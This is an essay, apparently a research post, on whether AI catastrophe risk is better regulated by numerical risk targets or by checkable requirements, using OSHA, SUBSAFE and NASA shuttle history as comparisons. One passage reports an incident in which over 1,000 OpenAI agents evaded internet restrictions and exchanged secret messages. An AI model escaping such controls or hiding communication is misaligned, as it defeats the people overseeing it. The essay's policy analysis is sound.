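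Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve wider use, but that their results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. The evidence also may not apply to preventing catastrophes. Factories release toxic chemicals every day, so managers can see whether a plan to reduce releases is working, and wasting less material saves money. A plan to prevent an explosion may cost money every year and produce no visible result.

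BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was subject to OSHA's rule. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid was more than 150 feet deep, but the level gauge showed less than ten feet, and a separate alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed through a vent stack that opened to the air, and the vapor exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors, who were in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack, and injured about 180 people.

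The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the refinery had put the trailers through its procedure for reviewing changes, but people moved in before managers had completed the safety actions the review required. Operators had also let the tower overfill during earlier startups, and managers had not investigated these near misses. OSHA found about 300 violations after the explosion and fined BP $21 million. Texas City is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a firm follows the rule faithfully, but it does show that a large company can have the required procedures for years without following them properly. The Safety Board also found that OSHA had carried out very few of the in-depth process safety inspections that might have exposed this.

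### AI laws that require a plan

AI law is closer to OSHA's rule than to the Dutch risk limit. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to write a safety framework. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties on large developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

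| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must write | Safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | Public safety framework and a public report on each new model | Public safety framework | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Reports required |
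| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum probability of catastrophe | None | None | None | None |

Developers must also follow the frameworks they write. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and New York has the same maximum for a first violation.

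All four let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU code, a company divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, decides which tiers are acceptable and explains why. California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The word "material" does not specify a probability, and neither does "threaten" in Anthropic's draft bill.

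Advanced AI meets Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for mandating management systems. Governments cannot measure the risk of catastrophe well. The leading developers use similar methods, but those methods change so quickly that a technology standard might be out of date within a year. The argument that firms know best is weaker for AI than for chemicals. AI developers know their models better than regulators do, but they often cannot predict what a new model will do, whereas an engineer at an ammonia plant can say what happens when a valve sticks.

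The state laws also have some advantages over OSHA's rule. California and New York make AI developers publish their frameworks, so rivals, journalists and researchers can look for gaps, whereas a chemical plant keeps its hazard analysis on site for staff and inspectors to read. American food regulators did not approve fish processors' plans in advance, but Canada's better-funded regulator did. AI regulators would have far fewer firms to supervise, perhaps a dozen large developers, so a government could afford to examine every plan closely before a model's release.

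But because AI has so little settled good practice, inspectors would have no industry code to consult if a framework promised "appropriate" filters.

AI developers also have a stronger incentive not to look for problems. A developer that searches hard for a dangerous ability and finds one may have to delay a product worth billions. A $1 million fine would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws. Independent testing could help, because an outside evaluator has less to lose from finding the problem. California's whistleblower protections could also help, since employees will often know which tests their company chose not to run.

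The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. This schedule implements a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Among the bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

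### What the companies' plans contain

These laws enforce plans that companies write themselves, so their strength depends on what the plans contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the source of the low marks for risk tolerance mentioned earlier, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment.

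Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 51%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
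| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

In the analysis and evaluation category, a company would state how much risk it accepts and show that its safeguards keep the risk below that level. Even the best commitments from all the companies combined score only 28% in this category, so copying competitors would still leave most of the requirements unmet. In governance, however, some companies already make strong commitments that most of the others could adopt without any advance in science. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer.

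The frameworks were also weak at finding new dangers, which is the main purpose of a hazard analysis in a chemical plant. Most companies tracked two to four familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None committed to a process for discovering risks outside its list, and none scored above 10% on this.

Many commitments would be hard to break because they are loosely worded. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate", often without saying who would make the final decision. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under California's law. Fining companies for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

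Some frameworks allowed developers to lower their standards if competitors lowered theirs. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little to the total risk. This reasoning may hold for one company, but if every company followed it, the least careful developer could set the standard for all.

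These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a short document. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores predate Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026. Even so, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so a company can dispute a score by pointing to any passage it thinks they misread.

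Companies can also rewrite their plans. A draft of xAI's framework included capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released its Grok 4 model, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. California now requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they may still weaken the frameworks.

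## The argument for replacing the target with requirements

Written out in full, the argument for substitution has five premises:

1. Nobody can verify that an advanced AI system meets the risk target.
2. Inspectors can verify that it meets deterministic and process requirements.
3. Meeting the requirements lowers the risk.
4. Meeting them lowers the risk enough.
5. No better response is available.

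Regulators should therefore make developers satisfy the requirements instead of the target.

The conclusion needs every premise. Inspectors could easily enforce a rule that developers print their safety plans on blue paper, but the rule would protect nobody. A rule that developers add one more filter might reduce the risk slightly but still leave it 100 times too high.

Nobody can verify a strict limit on catastrophe, but testers can check some other limits, such as a maximum miss rate for a filter. Regulators can keep those, so the argument for replacing targets applies only to harms too rare or too terrible to count. Loosening the limit on catastrophe until someone could verify it would not solve the problem, because few people would accept the result. By the 3/n rule, a catastrophe-free year for the 100 systems in the earlier example could confirm no stricter limit than a 3% annual risk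 of mass death per system.

### The loss of the Thresher

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, has relied on a version of this argument since 1963. It grew out of a disaster.

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), delivered to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that bore the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been bad, but Thresher still went to sea. One or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room.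 Spray then shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days later and issued its requirements that December. Forty years later, Sullivan still called the exact cause of the sinking unknown. The Navy would have needed to understand the accident much better to estimate the risk credibly, but it already knew enough to require sound joints and a ballast system that worked at depth. One of the main attractions of substitution is that it allows action before the science is settled, which matters for AI because the science may take decades.

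### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE aims to keep a submarine's hull watertight and to ensure that the submarine can recover from flooding. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy identifies the structures and equipment that serve these aims and applies strict rules to all of them.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) explains that certifying a Navy submarine depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that somebody can verify. This requirement rules out probabilistic risk assessment. For a hull weld, the evidence might include the welder's qualification in that particular procedure, calibration records for the instruments, an X-ray and the welder's signature. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine, and a weld whose record is missing does not count toward certification, even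 if the weld is good.

Three offices share the authority. A program manager is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office, for safety and quality, checks that the other two follow the rules. Sullivan told Congress that each of them can stop a certification until somebody resolves its concern. The Navy reviews the evidence before a new submarine's first sea trials and again before it allows unrestricted operations.

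The Navy's non-combat submarine losses fell sharply after SUBSAFE began in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 15 submarines by Leveson's count and 16 by Sullivan's. In the nearly 50 years that followed, it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had shortened its overhaul and put off the inspections. The inspections might not have saved it, since Leveson considers an exploding torpedo the most likely cause and Sullivan said the program would not have prevented the loss.

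The long comparison makes SUBSAFE look better than it should, because 12 of Leveson's 15 losses came before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were cruder. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three, or one every six years. Even at that rate, it would have lost about eight more by 2011, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 0.3%. More direct evidence comes from 2005, when the submarine San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on. One sailor died, but the inner hull held and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

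### What AI developers could and could not copy

The rules work partly because engineers know what a submarine has to withstand. They can calculate the water pressure at any depth and how strong the hull must be, and they can test samples of the steel. They can also inspect each valve and pipe separately. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI models have no components that engineers can evaluate independently. AI developers also can't easily draw a boundary like SUBSAFE's, because a general-purpose model could contribute to many kinds of harm and almost any part of its training might affect those harms.

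A submarine also takes about five years to build, which leaves time to collect evidence that remains useful for decades. The Navy pays for the submarine, writes the rules and sends its own people to sea. Sullivan noted that designers and senior managers routinely join the sea trials. An AI company, by contrast, has customers waiting and competitors close behind.

The separation of powers would be much easier to copy. At most AI companies, the same executives ultimately control the release date, the safety standard and the staff who check it. Without solving the science of AI, a law could have a public standards body set the standard and an inspectorate check compliance, with power to stop a release. It could also require signed records of what data a company used, which tests it ran and who approved each exception.

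### Can inspectors verify the requirements?

The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), the latest official review of SUBSAFE, shows what enforceable rules look like. It examined maintenance on three submarines. In June 2023, squadron inspectors had rated the program aboard one of them, the New Hampshire, below standard and listed six deficiencies. Two needed immediate correction, which the crew had to finish before the submarine could leave port. In 2024 and 2025, headquarters audits of the office that manages attack submarines produced 15 recommendations. Fourteen were closed by April 2026, and the remaining one concerned an office that had not kept certain records properly. An inspector who doubted a risk estimate would have found it much harder to say what was wrong and what would count as fixing it.

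The most serious objection is that people can forge checkable evidence. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes how Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings over 32 years. The fraud covered more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines. Every layer of auditing missed it until a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017.

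In a more recent case, some welders at Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia "knowingly violated weld procedures", according to the company's president, quoted in Stars and Stripes (2024). Other shipbuilders discovered the problem. *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (Air Force Times, 2024) reports that the Navy's technical authority judged that the welds did not affect the safety of the three ships already in service.

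These cases weaken the claim that inspectors can verify the requirements, because inspectors often verify only the paperwork. But each false record contained a specific claim about a particular piece of steel, so somebody could later prove it false. After the foundry fraud, the Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the affected parts and the risk to the submarines, and Thomas went to prison. But an analyst who takes an optimistic failure rate from a respectable handbook commits no crime, even if a different handbook would have given a rate 100 times higher. Requirements therefore leave managers less room to adjust the answer when a deadline approaches.

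AI regulators should still expect some cheating and design the checks accordingly. An inspector could rerun a sample of a developer's safety tests on the released model instead of reading the company's summary. Workers close to the job brought both Navy cases to light, which strengthens the argument for protecting whistleblowers.

### Borrowed words

An inspector also needs to know what a requirement means. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", or borrowing the terms of safety engineering without its methods. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and their main concern is the military use of general-purpose models.

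One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is the safety case. In older industries, a safety case is an argument that a system meets an existing target. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set the target that systems would have to meet. Another example is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds, but in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that officials who recognize the terms may approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

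Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint from within safety engineering. They found a published AI safety case in which the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack rested on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety".

Probing a model for harmful answers is useful whatever people call it, and Feakins and colleagues agree that such tests could form an important part of an evaluation. Words often change meaning when they move to a new field, but the vocabulary matters once it enters a law. A duty to "conduct red-teaming" is checkable only if the rule specifies who attacks the model, what help they get, how long they have and which results count as a failure. Without those details, two companies could both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

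### Does compliance lower the risk?

A clear requirement can still do no good. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the low accident rates of aviation, nuclear power and defense as evidence that safety engineering works. This evidence is reasonable, but these industries also have expensive equipment, experienced staff and decades of lessons from accidents, and controlled studies of safety practices are rare. It is also hard to tell how much of SUBSAFE's success came from its inspections and audits, because the Navy introduced better valves and ballast systems along with them.

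A requirement is easier to defend when one can explain how it prevents harm. Ultrasonic inspection finds weak joints, and replacing a weak joint removes one way for water to enter, whether the total risk of sinking is one in 100 or one in 10,000. Similarly, keeping an AI model's trained parameters on isolated computers makes them harder to steal, which is clear without an estimate of the total risk.

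Requirements can also improve the engineering itself, even if no regulator reads the results. A team that must record why it made each choice is more likely to notice a bad one, and the next team can learn from the record. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. They think much of the work on AI safety cases starts too late, when developers look for faults in a finished model that is ready for release. A process requirement could apply earlier, for instance by making developers decide before training whether to leave dangerous biology papers out of the data.

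The benefits can fade, though. Reviews of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and Sullivan told Congress that people had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The Navy, which had until then audited only individual submarines, began to audit shipyards and its own headquarters as well. It now gives everyone in the program yearly training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

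Complying with well-chosen requirements plausibly lowers the risk, as long as somebody keeps enforcing them. But this claim doesn't quantify the risk that remains.

### How much is enough?

Suppose a set of requirements reliably cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If the risk was 10% a year, 1% remains, which is twice what the government in the earlier example allows in its first year (0.5%). If the risk was 0.1%, 0.01% remains, which is well below that limit. Inspections could give the same results in both cases. Deciding whether the requirements lower the risk enough therefore means judging how much risk remains and how much is acceptable, and replacing the target with requirements left out both judgments.

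SUBSAFE also depends on judgments about risk. It is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance", which has no number attached, so somebody must decide what is reasonable. When a part doesn't meet the standard, the Navy's technical experts can approve an exception if they find the risk acceptable, a judgment they make in words.

The Navy could eventually check its judgments against experience. If it had an average of 100 certified submarines in service over 48 years, the 3/n rule would put the yearly chance of losing any given submarine below about one in 1,600. Nobody could have shown this in 1963, so the Navy had to adopt the requirements first and learn afterward that they were good enough. That was a reasonable risk, because a mistake would have killed one crew and led to stricter rules. AI regulators could responsibly take the same risk with scams or faulty medical advice, but not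 with extinction, because nobody would be left to tighten the rules.

Defining "enough" as meeting the requirements would avoid the problem, but it would make the fourth premise true by definition and leave people no safer. Touzet and colleagues describe a related practice in AI safety cases, whose writers often replace a claim they cannot test with a similar one they can. For example, they might replace "this model will not help anyone make a weapon" with "novices who used this model did no better on a laboratory quiz". The second claim is useful evidence for the first, but a catastrophe could still happen if the second is true and the first is false.

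Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives, courts and civil society to first decide how much harm is tolerable, and engineers then to show that each system stays within that limit for a particular use. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. This would take the decision away from companies that profit from a lenient limit, but it would not make the limit verifiable.

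The argument therefore works best for harms that are limited, frequent enough to be counted, or similar to something engineers already understand. Its fourth premise is unproven for the worst AI catastrophes. Supporters can correctly say that imperfect requirements are better than none, but that defense depends on there being no better response.

### Refusing permission until safety is shown

The obvious alternative is for a regulator to refuse to let anyone build or use a system until somebody can show that it is safe enough, as the British inspectorate did with Sizewell B's software.

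This view gained political support in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation to slow development, but critics say it would still allow dangerous progress.

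Of these proposals, a permanent ban does not depend on evidence, while a pause until safeguards exist would end once Congress had passed suitable requirements, so it is compatible with substitution. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, makes the demand closest to refusal in the strict sense. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) argues that developers must have "clear evidence that the systems are safe" before they create AI that rapidly improves itself, and that they are nowhere near having it.

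The strength of this position is that nobody has to prove the danger is large. Its main difficulty is deciding what evidence would be clear enough, because refusal changes who bears the consequences of doubt without settling how much doubt is acceptable. Requiring developers to verify a one-in-a-million limit would amount to a ban. If the regulator accepts good test results and safeguards instead, it is back to judging requirements.

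Opponents also object that waiting would delay the benefits of AI. Suppose that waiting ten years would delay medical advances that could save a million lives a year. The ten million lives lost would be one in 800 of the eight billion people alive today. By this crude measure, waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so opponents who make this objection are also relying on a probability they cannot verify. Ralston replies that society could get many of the benefits from specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and from wider use of existing models. Fewer benefits would then be delayed, although nobody knows how many future advances would need more general systems.

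Rival countries are a harder problem, because if one stops and another continues, the danger remains and the country that stopped has less influence over how others build the technology. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, answers that a superintelligence beyond human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one. This gives rivals a reason to negotiate, but it does not show that they would agree or keep their word. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the comparison with an arms race. They note that Starr developed strict safety limits for nuclear power during the actual arms race with the Soviet Union, and that a military that rushes unreliable AI into service gives its enemies weaknesses to exploit. Their argument is strong for weapons and infrastructure but weaker against someone who thinks the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive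 advantage. Strict requirements also slow a country down, so the worry about falling behind rivals is not by itself a reason to prefer requirements over refusal.

Delay might also create new dangers. Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could advance suddenly when it ended. Safety researchers need capable models to study. Some work might also move to countries or companies that hide it. These risks are real, but they would depend on how the pause was designed. For example, a government could limit the largest training runs while letting researchers keep studying existing models.

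A rule that covered only public release would miss some of the danger. Sanders describes an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI itself was running the agents. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would have to require companies to get permission before training or testing a powerful model internally, much as the Navy reviews a submarine before its first sea trials.

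SUBSAFE shows that refusal and requirements can work together. A submarine stays in port by default and can leave only when there is evidence that it meets the requirements. An AI regulator could adopt the same default and ask for stronger evidence as models become more dangerous. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases, but will probably need significant research breakthroughs to produce them for future systems. Under such a rule, some of today's models might get permission while much more powerful ones had to wait for those breakthroughs.

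## What is lost without a number

A regulator who makes permission depend on requirements, as the Navy does, still has to compare dangers, add them up and notice when they have grown too large. A risk target, or the estimates behind one, seems to help with all three tasks. Supporters of replacing targets with requirements reply that a number nobody could verify never helped, but they are right about only some of the losses.

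### Knowing where to look first

In the 1960s, NASA was well placed to lead the world in probabilistic risk assessment. A NASA guide for managers repeats a "legend" about why it didn't. Early in the Apollo program, someone calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the answer was so low that the agency gave up such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA relied instead on a method in which engineers examined how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. Parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle went on a critical items list.

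NASA's list of shuttle parts graded how bad each part's failure would be, not how likely it was. By the end of 1982, the booster joint that later destroyed Challenger had the highest grade, as did a great many other parts. NASA signed a waiver and kept flying. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that such a grade does not show how much a part contributes to the total risk.

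NASA also had no agreed figure for the whole shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones.

After the accident, NASA funded Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study some part of the shuttle. According to Stanford News, she expected NASA to work hard on the cause of the last disaster and wanted to "get the next one". In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she recalls that the head of mission safety and some of the astronauts were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat during reentry.

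Paté-Cornell and a graduate student, Paul Fischbeck, used data from the first 33 flights. Their study, *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divides the surface into zones and estimates four probabilities for each:

- that a tile comes off, because debris hits it or the bond is poor
- that the tiles next to it follow
- that heat burns through the bare patch
- that the burn disables a critical system underneath

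Two identical tiles can therefore carry very different risks if one covers a fuel line and the other covers empty space.

About 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the tile risk, so the average tile in that group carried about 32 times as much risk as the average tile outside it. A crew with time to recheck 15% of the tiles would cover about 15% of the risk by picking tiles at random and about 85% by following the study. A rule that every tile must pass the same bond test gives the crew no reason to start in one place rather than another. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at the Kennedy Space Center did special testing on some of the zones.

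The ranking covered only tiles. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank broke a carbon panel on the front edge of Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. Even a perfect ranking of the tiles would not have drawn attention to that panel. INFORMS, a professional society, made the tile study available again the month Columbia was lost, through a notice titled *Space shuttle risk assessment again available from Operations Research Association* (2003).

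Nobody had verified the tile probabilities, but a ranking needs less accuracy than a target does. If every estimate were ten times too high, the same 15% of the tiles would still carry 85% of the risk. The order can change only if the estimates are wrong by different factors, which is a bigger worry for AI. The steps of a cyberattack are similar enough to compare, but there are no shared data for comparing a terrorist's use of a chatbot with a model that escapes control. Even so, a rough comparison would be more useful than the one available now. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Fable 5.1 "low" for both misalignment and automated AI research, so the ratings don't indicate which of the two deserves the next $100 million.

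This loss comes from giving up the estimates rather than the limit. A regulator could drop the limit and still require the estimates, but NASA's history suggests that an agency may not make them unless someone insists.

### Adding up ten developers

Suppose ten AI developers all pass the same inspection. Their certificates would be the same whether each developer still has a 0.01% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. At 0.01% each, the total is about 0.1%, a fifth of what the government in the earlier example allows in its first year. At 0.1% each, the total is about 1%, which is twice the first-year allowance and as much as the government would accept for all time.

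If the developers submitted figures instead, the regulator could keep accounts:

| | Estimated risk this year |
|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.20% |
| Developers B and C, at 0.05% each | 0.10% |
| Developers D to J, at 0.01% each | 0.07% |
| Total | 0.37% |
| Left from the year's 0.5% | 0.13% |

An eleventh developer with an estimated risk of 0.15% would have to wait until one of the others became safer, but under pass-or-fail rules it would get the eleventh certificate.

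The accounts would also carry over from year to year. After this year, the government would have 0.63% left for the whole of the future. If nothing had gone wrong, officials might be tempted to reset the limit to 1%, but a government that did so every year and used the full amount each time would be accepting about a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. Anyone who kept the accounts would notice this, but no one could see it from a series of renewed certificates.

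Addition has another advantage, which is that it works even if the developers' failures are connected. For any set of possible catastrophes, the chance that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B or ... or J) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + ... + P(J).

Shared causes can only make the true total risk smaller than the sum of the developers' individual risks. The regulator therefore does not need to show that the developers' failures are independent, as an engineer must when multiplying the failure rates of several layers of protection. However, the sum omits any catastrophe that isn't attributed to a single developer, such as one caused by an interaction between two companies' models.

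However, one bad estimate can make the total badly wrong. Suppose ten developers each report a risk of 0.01%, and nine are right, but the tenth's true risk is 100 times higher. The reported total is 0.1% and the true total is 1.09%. Errors of that size are common in this field, so the accuracy of the total would depend mostly on how much the least accurate company underestimated its risk. A government that stops adding up these estimates loses very little, because they never gave it a working risk budget.

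Regulation without a numerical risk target may still lose sight of the total risk from all developers. Even without trustworthy figures, a regulator can tell that 20 similar systems are more dangerous than ten, and that each would have to be about twice as safe to keep the total the same. But an inspector who examines one developer at a time may never consider this. Anthropic argued earlier that its model would add little risk if a competitor had already released something similar. Ten companies could each make the same argument about the other nine, so somebody should be considering the total.

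The same problem arises inside a single company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The report treats the risk from each type of misalignment as the product of three factors: the chance that it exists, the harm it would do, and the chance that the company's safeguards fail to prevent that harm. But it describes these factors in words instead of numbers. For a hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, the post lists the first factor as "very low", the second as not mentioned and the third as "somewhat low".

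Readers cannot multiply ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low", and if they substitute their own numbers they will get different answers. If the harm is treated as certain, a reader who takes "very low" as one in 1,000 and "somewhat low" as one in ten gets one in 10,000. Another who takes them as one in 100 and one in three gets one in 300, about 33 times as high.

### A signal to stop

A developer can meet deterministic and process requirements however dangerous its model is. If a company's next model raises the yearly risk from 0.01% to 1%, the company may still pass inspection because it has the same filters and a recent audit. British nuclear regulators can tell an operator who has done everything practicable that the plant is still too dangerous to run, but a checklist gives a regulator no basis for that judgment.

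Capability thresholds are supposed to fill this gap, but someone has to decide when a model has crossed one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published safety tests, quotes results from an exercise in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on hard scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what kind of higher score would have changed that conclusion.

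Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, but people still disagree about whether its models have reached it. METR, which tests AI models and had extensive access to the company's private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate of the speedup as about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three, and objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. A threshold like this can give a warning while the risk is still low, but it doesn't limit how high the risk may go after that.

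NASA's experience suggests that an unverifiable number would have done no better. Managers who believed the risk of failure was one in 100,000 had no reason to stop flying. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, which were not designed to erode. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

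A rule against flying with O-rings that erode would have grounded the shuttle without any estimate of probability. The night before the launch, the booster maker's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier launch. Following that advice would also have grounded the shuttle, but their managers overruled them. Where people already know the warning sign, a deterministic requirement is a better signal than a risk target.

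The difficulty is with dangers that no rule covers, where an estimate too rough to show that a system is safe may still be good enough to show that it isn't. Feynman rejected the managers' figure of one shuttle failure in 100,000 flights without a detailed model. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed. He thought that great care might get the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Since each shuttle had two boosters, the managers' figure would have required each booster to be at least 200 times as reliable as one that failed once in 1,000 flights.

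*Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a news report on a later NASA review, which concluded that the early flights were much more dangerous than even the engineers had thought. The review put the chance of disaster at about one in nine for each of the first nine flights. At that level of risk, the chance of nine safe flights in a row is about 35%, so the early successes were weak evidence of safety.

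Losing the numerical limit is serious. If the law limits the risk to 0.5% a year and a company's own researchers put it at 5%, outsiders can demand that the company stop, and the company has to explain why its researchers are wrong by a factor of ten. Under a law that only lists requirements, the same estimate is an alarming opinion that the company has no duty to answer.

### Rules that get stricter every year

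The government in the earlier example halves its ceiling every year, but it cannot halve a requirement to have a filter or an annual audit. It could require a second filter, which might miss the same requests as the first.

Without a fixed point for comparison, requirements can also gradually loosen. Feynman describes how this happened with the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with an FAA practice that allows an engine to run for a certain time only if two sample engines have each run twice as long without failing. Engineers kept replacing major parts, so NASA began to apply the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then turbine blades in a fuel pump started to crack. NASA limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which the earliest cracks then known had appeared, and so dropped the factor of two. Later tests found cracks at 1,150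 seconds. The FAA counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Each step had an argument for it, and Feynman conceded that the last argument might be correct, since a crack may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it. But nobody had to work out how much risk each change added, or whether the total stayed within a limit. AI developers revise their standards too. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons in its August 2026 report. If the company had also stated a maximum risk, critics could have asked whether the new thresholds were consistent with it.

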